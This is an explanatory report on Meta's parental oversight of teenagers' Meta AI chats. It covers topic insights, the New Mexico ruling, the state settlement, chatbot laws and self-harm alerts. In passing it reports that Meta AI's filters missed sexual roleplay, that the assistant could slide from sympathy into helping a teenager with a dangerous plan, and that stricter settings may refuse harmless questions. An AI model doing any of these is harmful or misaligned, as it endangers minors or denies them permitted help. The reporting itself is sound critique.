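In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 to find out what parents would like to know about their children's chats. The researchers wrote twelve short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, with the help of a language model, and showed them to the parents. In one, the child wants to get around a school firewall, and in another the child asks for a harsh "roast"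 of someone at school.

Twenty of the 24 parents wanted an alert when something concerning came up, 13 wanted to be able to read full transcripts afterwards, and eight wanted summaries. (Parents could ask for more than one.) Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often and leaned toward alerts. Only a few raised concerns about their children's privacy, and some parents said safety should come first.

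One parent described a weekly summary of "certain keyword topics", with no need for an immediate notice, which is much like the Insights tab. But the word "certain" suggests that this parent wants to follow particular subjects, whereas Meta uses the same sixteen topics for everyone.

The parents often reacted more strongly to what a prompt suggested about the child than to the chatbot's reply. Twenty worried that a child might intend harm. One wanted to know what state of mind would lead a child to ask for a really mean roast. Meta's topics wouldn't show a child's intent or state of mind, since the firewall question would presumably appear under Technology and the roast under Writing or Relationships, along with kind prompts.

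Driscoll and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to represent parents in general, and that the examples may have drawn parents' attention to dangers they wouldn't otherwise think about. Parents who have just read about a child starting a fire in secret will probably ask for more oversight than parents thinking about homework. The researchers also didn't interview any children.

The parents in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) also wanted alerts, both for crises and for topics such as sex, drugs and bullying. They wanted an alert to explain what had happened and suggest how to respond, not just report keywords. One proposed weekly summaries that would flag words like "suicide" and help parents decide what to ask. Meta's guide offers general advice on starting a conversation, but the tab doesn't supply the context those parents wanted. The experts in the study,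 however, feared that constant oversight would make young people less open with the chatbot. Outside a crisis, they preferred that it offer practical help or a professional contact instead of alerting a parent.

Both studies suggest that most parents wouldn't choose a topic list first. That isn't a decisive objection to the list, because parents may want things that would make their teenagers stop talking. Testing this would require asking teenagers what they would accept, which neither study did.

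### What parents tend to miss

Reddit posts give some idea of how differently the two generations describe chatbots. For *What Parents Can See* (2026), Berkane, Bischops and colleagues collected 1,628 posts from January 2023 to July 2026 about young people's use of AI companions. They counted any chatbot used for purposes such as emotional support or roleplay as a companion, so the posts also cover assistants such as ChatGPT. Human coders developed the categories, and a language model applied them to the full set after the researchers checked its work against human coding.

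| Subject of the post | Posts in teenagers' forums | Posts in parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual interaction | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. A parent may see that a teenager is up all night with a chatbot, and sexual messages stand out if the parent reads the chat. But a teenager's complaints about a fight with a friend look like any other conversation. The strategies parents described fit this explanation, as 39% of their posts mentioned restriction and 37% supervision, but only 3% mentioned using the chatbot together.

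The comparison is limited because only 139 of the posts came from parents' forums and, as far as anyone knows, the parents weren't related to the teenagers. A parent who finds a sexual chat on a teenager's phone is also more likely to ask strangers for help than one who finds complaints about schoolwork, so part of the difference may reflect what alarms parents enough to write about it.

If the explanation is right, it justifies the Insights tab better than any of the monitoring studies do. If a teenager talked to Meta AI about a fight with a friend, the parent would see Relationships on the list, whereas previously they would have had no sign of the conversation. But Berkane and colleagues cite research in which experts on child development looked for patterns over time while parents reacted to single events, and a weekly list without counts gives parents little help in finding such patterns.

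Berkane and colleagues recommend that parents talk with their children about how they use these systems instead of relying on signs of that use. Their paper cites a 2026 study in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

### A test of the Insights tab

No study of the Insights tab appears to have come out by December 2026, and Meta's launch announcement doesn't cite one. Meta released the tab in five countries first and promised it to other supervising parents "in the coming weeks", so it could have compared families with and without the tab during that time. The comparison would have been weak, since families in, say, Britain and Germany differ in many other ways and parents had little time to change their habits.

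A randomized trial would be much more convincing. Researchers could recruit families that already use supervision and whose teenagers use Meta AI, and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. The first group of parents would get nothing new, the second would get only Meta's conversation starters, and the third would get the starters and the tab. Meta would have to hide the tab from the first two groups, which should be easy because it has already switched the tab on country by country.

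A trial needs the group with only the conversation starters because, without it, researchers could credit the list with conversations that a good set of questions would have started anyway.

The researchers would then question parents and teenagers separately. They could ask both whether they had talked with each other about AI, and have parents guess which subjects their teenager had raised with any chatbot. Comparing these guesses with the teenager's confidential answers would show whether parents had become better informed or merely more confident. Teenagers could also report whether they had moved sensitive questions to another chatbot, stopped asking them or got into trouble over a topic.

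The analysis should include families who never opened the tab or who left supervision. Without them, the results would describe only the families who liked the tool.

The trial would need roughly 3,300 families, which Meta could presumably find among its American users even if enrolment is low. Suppose that, without the tab, 20% of parents would talk to their teenager about appropriate AI use within six months, in line with the study that Berkane and colleagues cite, and that the tab raised this to 25%. Researchers would need about 1,100 families in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

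Serious harm would be harder to detect. If 1% of teenagers would face threats or violence over their chatbot use without the tab and 2% with it, the researchers would need about 2,300 families per group to detect the difference. They would also need a way for teenagers to report abuse without their parents finding out, and a plan for protecting those who reported it. Frightened teenagers might still not answer honestly, and abusive parents might refuse to take part.

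## March to August 2026: court cases and laws

Meta launched the Insights tab a month after juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against the company over harm to young people. Meta had promised the tab in October 2025, before either trial began, so the verdicts don't explain why it exists. By the end of August, a New Mexico judge had banned romantic and sexual chatbot conversations with minors in that state. Most other states had settled with Meta on terms that give parents more control over Instagram and Facebook but include no such ban.

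### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

The New Mexico jury reached its verdict on 24 March 2026, after a trial that began on 2 February. It found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by failing to describe the risks of its platforms accurately.

To set the penalty, jurors had to estimate how many of the state's users under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. For comparison, Meta's data showed about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

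The penalty was for what Meta told the public or left out, not for any particular chatbot reply. The judge addressed chatbots only in the second phase.

On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta's share was $4.2 million. The case was about features such as endless scrolling, not chatbots.

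### The New Mexico order

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase in May without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Meta had compared itself to a factory that a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment, bringing the total in the case to $942 million.

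Meta argued that the claim was barred by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Judge Biedscheid disagreed because the state was suing over Meta's design choices, not users' posts. But when he ruled on remedies, he declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because these features affect how Meta presents content (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

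Biedscheid expressed no such worry about chatbots. That makes sense if a chatbot's reply is Meta's own product, as Douek argued when the leaked rules came out. But he didn't give this as his reason, and Meta could still object on free-speech grounds.

Under the order, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor.

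Biedscheid reasoned that Meta had spent a lot of time in both phases describing how teenagers get around its age checks and safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that Meta should expect users, including teenagers, to provoke or misuse a chatbot. By that reasoning, Meta would not have much of an excuse if a 15-year-old coaxed Meta AI into flirting.

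"Prevent" is a strict requirement, and the judge didn't set an acceptable failure rate. Meta's filters still missed some sexual roleplay in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests. If the order is read literally, Meta would breach it each time this happened with a New Mexico teenager.

The ban also doesn't cover chatbot conversations about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and it doesn't require Meta to tell parents anything about what their children discuss with a chatbot. The labels in the Insights tab are too broad to help parents much in spotting violations.

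It isn't entirely clear which products the ban covers. Biedscheid applied it to "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots", which would include the assistant and the AI characters. But elsewhere he limited his orders to Facebook and Instagram and expressly excluded WhatsApp, where people can also use Meta AI. He didn't address the separate Meta AI app.

### What the order asks of parents

The bigger change for parents is that nobody under 18 in New Mexico may change the default safety settings without approval from a parent or guardian, unless they prove that they are legally emancipated. Under Meta's usual rule, 16- and 17-year-olds generally need permission only if a parent supervises them.

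Meta must also show a banner linking to its parents' guide and safety pages, once a month to adults and once a week to teenagers. It must pay for an education campaign in the state on topics including parental controls.

Biedscheid accepted that parents have a role in keeping children safe on Meta's platforms, but he wrote that "Meta's platforms ultimately create the need for the protection". He also found that Meta had made the parents' role harder by not giving people accurate information that they could easily find. The Insights tab does little to fix this, since it shows parents nothing about the assistant's failures.

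Biedscheid refused the state's request for a child safety monitor because he found the proposed standards vague. Instead, Meta must report to the court on its progress every June and December, and the state can go back to court if Meta falls short. The first report is due on 31 December 2026, unless an appeal pauses the order.

Education Week (2026) pointed out that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. The judge did set deadlines for a few tasks, such as discussing crime reports with the national center for missing children within 30 days, but not for the chatbot ban.

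### Appeals

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on the evening of the March verdict that the company disagreed with it and would appeal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*. In April, before the judge had decided on remedies, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

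The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. A long appeal could push the order's end date well past August 2031. An appeal could also overturn the chatbot ban, so families in New Mexico may not have it for the full five years.

### The settlement with the other states

A separate group of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. Their trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved a settlement.

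Reports differ on how many attorneys general took part. ComplexDiscovery explains that 51 signed the agreement behind the court's judgment and that Meta's count of 52 includes Texas. New Mexico isn't among them.

Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years. It will owe roughly $5.3 billion of that only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the default daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one, and the overnight block will run from 10 pm to 7 am instead of midnight to 6 am.

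Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes several new powers and notices for parents:

- A parent can require a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalize, and can require autoplay to stay off.
- Meta will tell parents when a teenager links a second account or interacts with a potentially suspicious one.
- Parents will get periodic updates on how much the teenager uses the apps and on any attempt to change protective settings.
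- Meta will encourage more parents to set up supervision.

The last item could affect the Insights tab most. If the settlement leads more parents to link accounts, more of them will be able to see the list of topics, even though the settlement's new notices don't include that list.

Most of the terms last ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stresses that they are legally binding, whereas Meta could previously change its own policies freely. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried that teenagers might find "backdoors" around the parental controls.

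### The auditor and the ban on misleading claims

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the auditor will have "expansive access" to information, regular reports and the right to raise concerns with the attorneys general. Swift's *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor key to the agreement, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect.

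An auditor with real access could answer questions that parents can't. While checking the new parental tools, the auditor might find out how many supervising parents open Family Center, but parents would benefit directly only if the findings became public.

The settlement also bars Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. This ban could cover statements about the Insights tab if the tab counts as a safety feature. A state would have a weak case over the launch announcement's vague description of sub-topics, since Meta's help page explains them correctly. But if the ban extends to chatbots, a plainly false claim about how well Meta AI protects teenagers could now put Meta in breach of a court order.

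### Whether the settlement covers Meta AI

The summaries that Meta and California published list no duties that mention Meta AI or chatbots. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino he had hoped a national settlement would include his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors".

Meta's promise to keep teenagers in the 13+ content setting by default may still affect Meta AI indirectly, because Meta uses that setting to limit the assistant's replies as well as posts. Meta can quietly drop the limit on replies unless the promise covers them too.

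It's also unclear from Meta's summary of the settlement whether time spent talking to Meta AI counts toward the new daily limit. Meta exempts direct messaging from this limit and the overnight block so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, and on Instagram people talk to Meta AI in the same inbox they use to message friends. Under Meta's older supervision tools, time spent with chatbots counted toward the limit a parent set. If it doesn't count toward the new one, a teenager who has run out of time for videos could still talk to the chatbot at 1 am.

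The two summaries also don't commit Meta to keeping the Insights tab. Meta launched the tab voluntarily, and it seems to have remained voluntary.

The New Mexico order and the settlement differ most on chatbots and outside checks:

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with other states |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual chatbot conversations with minors | Banned | No ban, according to Torrez |
| Default limit on use | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day |
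| Can a parent lift the limit? | The order provides no way to | Yes |
| New notices to parents about their own teenager | None | Use, attempted setting changes, second accounts, suspicious contacts |
| Outside check | Meta reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor for five years |
| Duration | Five years, paused during an appeal if Meta posts a bond | Ten years for most terms |

Two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, so on paper New Mexico's teenagers have a looser time limit than most others but better protection from flirtatious chatbot messages.

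### The argument over parents' role

Several critics object that the settlement relies too much on parents. The child advocacy group Fairplay told Gioino that the settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which brings lawsuits over technology, told Tech Policy Press that companies should make products safe from the start and that "we shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids".

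This criticism is only half right about the time limit and the overnight block. Both apply by default, even to teenagers whose parents have never heard of Family Center, and loosening them requires a parent. The criticism is much stronger for recommendations and autoplay, which stay on unless a teenager or a parent changes them. A 14-year-old who enjoys the videos has little reason to do so, and most parents will probably never look at the settings.

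EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for more action on how Meta uses personal data. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta will still want as much of young people's attention as it can get, because it sells that attention to advertisers. Both call for changes that parents can't make through a settings page.

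EFF, by contrast, objects to the settlement on behalf of teenagers. It worries about the control the settlement gives parents, and about the attorneys general enforcing limits on "age inappropriate content", because Meta has struggled to apply such limits without hiding information about sexuality, reproductive healthcare and abortion medication. A teenager who can't find that information in a feed might ask Meta AI, but it is also meant to avoid sexual subjects with under-18s.

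Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that giving families more choices is beneficial. But she warned that the settlement will subject all users to invasive age checks and restrict teenagers regardless of their individual needs.

Meta responds that it wants to "empower parents and support teens" and that no single company can do this alone, because teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. That is true, and it also applies to chatbots, though Meta used it to argue for limits on TikTok and YouTube. The argument suits Meta, because its rivals would lose teenagers' time too.

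Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, defended the terms as "real enforceable protections" that families would get within months. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, told Gioino that child safety advocates would always ask for more and that the states shouldn't "want the perfect to be the enemy of the good". Calvert (2026) also points out in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

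Chatbots are most likely missing because the case is old. The Colorado Attorney General traces it to an investigation that began in 2021, and the states sued over compulsive use, misleading safety claims and data from children under 13. But New Mexico also sued in 2023 and still got a chatbot ban, after winning the right to use chatbot records. The other states could perhaps have pushed for a ban too, at the risk of delaying the time limits or losing at trial.

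State attorneys general may return to the subject of AI chatbots. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that they "pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expect growing pressure on the companies that make them. The settlement also doesn't resolve thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which can continue.

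### American laws on chatbots and parents

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with what chatbots may say to children. They have paid less attention to what companies must show parents.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators need a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must publish it. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must:

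- disclose that the user is talking to an AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is the closest the law comes to a duty toward parents. It doesn't require companies to link parents' and teenagers' accounts, send parents alerts or list conversation topics, so a company could comply fully while a parent learned nothing about their own child's chatbot use.

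Meta's AI characters easily fit the definition, but the assistant is less clear-cut. The law exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A chatbot that gives teenagers advice on their friendships, and remembers it, probably doesn't qualify for that exemption.

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed this law in October 2025, he vetoed a stricter bill, Assembly Bill 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, sexual conversations or other specified harms. Newsom supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions would amount to a ban on minors using the technology.

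Two Senate bills from the autumn of 2025 gave parents different roles. Jon Husted's CHAT Act, as introduced, would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, and would make the company tell the parent immediately about any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. The GUARD Act, introduced by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors, so parents would have no companion use to supervise on services that complied.

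Gioino reports that two broader bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the App Store Accountability Act, got through committee in March 2026 and then stalled. Meta campaigns for laws that would make app stores check ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. That approval wouldn't let parents decide separately about Meta AI, because the assistant comes with Instagram.

According to Fortune (2026), Torrez was drafting New Mexico bills in August that would cover AI and chatbots as well as social media, including one that would remove the cap on penalties under the state's consumer protection laws. The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing on its case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), puts age verification first among its recommendations and doesn't mention chatbots. The state legislature's next regular session starts in January 2027.

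### Australia, the UK and Brazil

In Australia, industry codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 require companies to keep AI companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. As in California, the requirements cover how the chatbot behaves, not what parents can see.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but left gaps, especially for private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web or let users share content. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

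Britain's Children's Code, which the UK's data protection regulator has applied since 2021, bears more directly on the Insights tab. It sets standards for online services that children are likely to use. If a service lets parents monitor a child's activity, it should give the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored. The code is meant to protect children's privacy, so it limits secret monitoring but doesn't require companies to offer monitoring. Meta requires teenagers to agree to supervision and lets them see the same topics as their parents, which probably meets most of the standard.

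Brazil has the strictest rules on parental tools. ECA Digital, its child protection law for digital services, took effect in March 2026. Social networks must link the accounts of users up to the age of 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. Parents must be able to manage privacy settings, see how long the child spends on a service and identify the adults the child talks to. Meta usually lets a 15-year-old decline supervision, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory linking.

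The Brazilian law's minimum protections include regular expert review of AI tools and the option to disable functions that aren't essential to a service. The law doesn't require a list of chatbot topics. Instagram worked for years without Meta AI, so a Brazilian parent could argue that the assistant isn't essential and that Meta should provide a way to turn it off. Whether the argument succeeds would depend on how the regulator reads the law.

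Meta left Brazil out of the plan it announced in October 2025 but included it when the Insights tab launched on 23 April 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The law may have influenced that change, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

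## July to December 2026: self-harm alerts and the extension to more apps and countries

On 16 July 2026, three weeks before the New Mexico ruling, Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The labels in the topic list are too broad to show parents this risk.

According to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary on a study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, the share of young people who use AI chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a year. Most are presumably not suicidal, but some of those who are will tell a chatbot before they tell anyone at home.

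### The search alerts of February 2026

Meta had already started sending alerts about searches on Instagram. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), published on 26 February, a supervising parent gets an alert when a teenager tries several times in quick succession to search for suicide or self-harm. The relevant search terms include "suicide" and "self-harm", phrases that promote either, and phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to hurt themselves.

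Instagram blocks these searches and offers helplines instead of results, so the alert is about what a teenager tried to find rather than anything they saw.

Meta sends the alert inside the app and also by email, text message or WhatsApp, depending on which contact details it has. A parent who taps the in-app notice sees a full-screen message explaining that the teenager has repeatedly tried to search for such terms. The parent can then read expert advice on how to talk about it.

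Meta set the threshold at "a few searches" after analyzing how people search Instagram and consulting its suicide and self-harm advisers. It hasn't published the exact number or time period, which is reasonable because a teenager who knew the number could stay just below it. But a parent who gets no alert can't tell whether their child made no such searches or too few to reach the threshold. Because alerts depend on repeated searches, they would miss a teenager who searched once in despair but could be triggered by one researching a school presentation on suicide prevention.

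Meta told parents and teenagers in supervised families about the alerts before switching them on. This is fairer than monitoring teenagers secretly, but it also gives those who want to avoid an alert the chance to search somewhere else.

Meta made the announcement during two trials, the Associated Press reported (Ortutay, 2026). In it, Meta also promised that similar alerts for conversations with its AI would follow later in the year, and it released the first of them less than five months later.

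### From a chat to an alert

Suppose a 15-year-old tells Meta AI on Instagram that her family would be better off without her. Going by Meta's July announcement, this is what should happen next:

1. The assistant directs her to a crisis helpline and encourages her to talk to a parent or another adult she trusts, such as a counselor.
2. A separate AI system, which Meta built for this purpose, looks for signs of risk that the company worked out with experts.
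3. If the system flags the chat, a person reviews it.
4. If the chat suggests that she may be at risk, or if it isn't clear what she meant, Meta alerts the supervising parent.
5. The parent gets the alert along with expert advice on how to approach the conversation.

Meta's example of a chat that warrants an alert is one with "a clear reference to hurting themselves, even if that reference is subtle". "Clear" and "subtle" seem to conflict, but Meta probably means sentences like the girl's, which most adults would understand even though they don't mention death. The system's value depends a lot on how well it handles such sentences, because chatbots had already become better at recognizing explicit mentions of suicide by autumn 2025.

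Social Media Today reports that the alert includes links to support resources. Meta doesn't mention including an excerpt from the chat, so the parent apparently learns what kind of danger Meta suspects but not what the child wrote. Meta also doesn't mention telling the teenager about the alert, so a teenager whose parent raises the subject may have to work out how the parent knew.

A Meta reviewer reads the chat, though parents don't. This reduces the teenager's privacy, even when the chat turns out to be harmless. Meta doesn't explain who the reviewers are, what training they have or how quickly they work. If a teenager writes something alarming at 11 pm and a reviewer doesn't read it until nine the next morning, the alert may come too late.

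Meta promises to check every flagged chat by hand "as we continue to improve our detection", so it may stop these checks once it trusts the software.

### Why review matters: an illustrative calculation

Suicidal messages are probably rare among everything teenagers send to Meta AI, so even a good detector's flags will mostly be false alarms. The figures below are invented to show why.

Suppose teenagers have a million chats with Meta AI, and 1,000 of them (1 in 1,000) show a real risk. A detector that catches 90% of the risky chats flags 900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 chats, it adds 9,990 false flags. Of the 10,890 chats it flags, 900, or about 8%, show a real risk.

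This detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless chats, but there are 999 harmless chats for every risky one. If Meta sent an alert for every flag, roughly eleven in twelve alerts would frighten a family over a harmless chat. That share depends heavily on how rare risky chats are. If 1 chat in 100 showed a real risk, nearly half the flags would be right.

Reviewers can remove many of the false flags, but they will also dismiss some true ones. The table compares a strict team, which dismisses 95% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, with a cautious team, which dismisses 80% of the false flags and 1% of the true ones.

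| | Alerts sent | Alerts that are right | Risky chats with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10,890 | 8% | 100 |
| Strict review | about 1,310 | 62% | 190 |
| Cautious review | about 2,890 | 31% | 109 |

Meta has chosen something like the cautious version, since it alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous and accepts that some parents will get an alert without "real cause for concern". In the example, the cautious version catches 81 more teenagers at risk but produces about 1,500 more false alarms. Many parents would accept that trade-off, though it seems worse when the parent is violent.

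Nobody reviews the 100 chats that the detector missed, so the parents of those teenagers get no alert. Parents who know about the alerts may then wrongly assume that their child is fine.

Meta gave no real rates when it launched the alerts and doesn't seem to have published any by December. Parents don't know what share of alerts are right, how many chats reviewers dismiss or how many alerts Meta has sent. Meta could easily publish the last two figures. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, reviewers would have to read almost 10,000 unflagged chats to expect to find one missed case, which would intrude on teenagers who had given no sign of trouble.

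### What 75 clinicians reviewed

Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teenagers' mental health to review its assistant's replies about suicide and self-harm. For hundreds of prompts, they judged whether the reply was suitable for a teenager, what worked and what could be better.

Meta is using their comments to change how the assistant responds. For example, it wants Meta AI to acknowledge a teenager's feelings when suggesting a helpline, and not to end the conversation abruptly. This is sensible, because a teenager who has just admitted something frightening may take a phone number alone as a rejection.

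Meta had earlier promised that the assistant would not engage with teenagers on suicide. Acknowledging their feelings and keeping the conversation open, as the clinicians advise, is engaging to some extent, but it seems better than a flat refusal. It is hard to do safely, since Common Sense Media's testers found in 2025 that Meta AI could go from sympathizing with a teenager to helping with a dangerous plan.

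Meta quoted one clinician, Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist licensed in the US who teaches at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in South Korea. She was "struck by the rigor" of the review and said it covered the wider conversation and appropriate follow-up as well as the first reply. Her praise is some evidence that the review was rigorous, but Meta chose the quotation and didn't publish the results, so outsiders don't know what share of the replies the clinicians found unsuitable.

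The clinicians judged the assistant's replies to teenagers. Going by Meta's description, they didn't test the system that decides when to alert a parent.

### The plan to contact emergency services

In July, Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone may be about to take their own life. It doesn't appear to have launched this by early December. Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) also said Meta was still building it. Brunskill's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts* reported only that Meta was "exploring ways" to do it.

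Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram. It made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes how machine learning helps find such posts by detecting patterns in phrases and comments.

The risk of self-harm may be harder to detect in chats than in posts. Friends may reply to a worrying post to ask if the person is all right, and those replies are a useful clue that a private conversation with a chatbot lacks. However, a person may tell a chatbot things they would never post.

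A mistake could also do more harm here than with a parental alert. A false alarm could send police to the home of a teenager who was writing a short story. Meta intends to contact emergency services only when the danger is imminent, which should mean far fewer cases, but it hasn't explained how it will judge that or whether a person will check first. It also didn't report how many of the 19,000 referrals were warranted.

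The plan would cover adults as well as teenagers, so it wouldn't depend on a parent having set up supervision or on the user having given their true age. This is a big advantage over everything else Meta has offered.

### What experts think of the alerts

The case for the alerts is that a parent who receives one can stay with the child, call a doctor and lock away medicines, none of which a chatbot can do.

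Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center said of the search alerts that "empowering a parent to step in can be extremely important". Vicki Shotbolt, who runs Parent Zone, a British organization that advises families about life online, thought the alerts should give parents "greater peace of mind". That seems optimistic, because a teenager could be in danger without triggering an alert.

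Meta quoted Larry Magid, the head of the American online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, on the chat alerts. In ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk*, he accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but believes parents need to know when a child may be in danger. He had urged Meta to take this approach, so he was partly endorsing his own advice. Hinduja isn't fully independent either, since his center works with Meta on its guides for parents.

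The sharpest criticism from people who work in suicide prevention came in February, when Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, called the announcement of the search alerts "clumsy" and "fraught with risk", as DESIblitz reported. A mother might get a text at work telling her that her son has been searching for suicide, then have to decide on the bus home what to say to him. Meta's advice for parents may help, but a panicked parent may not read it.

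This objection only partly applies to the chat alerts, because a person checks each one before it is sent. Meta mentioned no such check for the search alerts, which seem to rely on counting searches. But human review doesn't prepare parents for the conversation that follows an alert.

Fairplay, the child advocacy group that later criticized the settlement, called the chat alerts "a step in the right direction" but saw little reason to trust them to work as advertised. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), staff attorney Brendan Bouffard cites the group's earlier finding that two-thirds of the safety tools for Instagram Teen Accounts were ineffective or didn't exist. That finding is a reason to test the alerts, but it doesn't show that they fail, because the research predates them.

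Bouffard's main complaint is that Meta designs its chatbots to keep users engaged and make them emotionally attached. He wants a law requiring safer design, and Fairplay helped two members of Congress introduce a bill, the People-First Chatbot Act. An alert comes late in the process he describes, after a teenager has started confiding in a chatbot.

None of these people had seen figures on how the chat alerts perform, and most of them are campaigners or safety advisers, not clinicians. They disagree partly about how parents will behave, which varies between families. A study could ask teenagers and parents what happened after an alert, but Meta hasn't announced one.

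### The Limited Content setting and the Meta AI app

In July, Meta extended its Limited Content setting to Meta AI. The setting restricts conversations in advance, whereas alerts come after a teenager has written something worrying. The default 13+ setting already rules out recipes for alcoholic drinks, for example, and under Limited Content the assistant declines "a broader range of prompts".

Meta doesn't list the extra prompts, so a parent who switches the setting on can't tell in advance whether it blocks questions about vaping, puberty or the plot of a horror film. The parent can find out only by asking the teenager or by trying some questions together.

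A stricter assistant isn't always safer. Meta AI already refused some harmless questions in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests, and this setting could make it refuse more of them.

In July, the Limited Content setting that parents could choose on Instagram restricted both the posts a teenager saw and what Meta AI would discuss. Parents who were worried only about the chatbot apparently had to restrict the posts too.

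On 5 October 2026 Meta brought supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics of their teenagers' conversations there from the last seven days and switch the app to Limited Content. CoRRiENTE reports that they can change the setting in the Meta AI app or in Family Center.

From April until this change, a teenager could avoid the Insights tab by asking the same question in the standalone Meta AI app instead of on Instagram. Someone who installs an app just to talk to an AI may also talk to it more than someone who comes across it in a list of messages, though Meta hasn't published figures on that.

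### Alerts on Facebook

On 29 October Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook. Parents who use supervision now get an alert if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms on Facebook or Instagram, according to *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026).

Bell adds that Meta would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI, and Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) says the alerts cover Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI. Parents who supervise a teenager only on Facebook therefore seem to have gained both kinds of alert that day.

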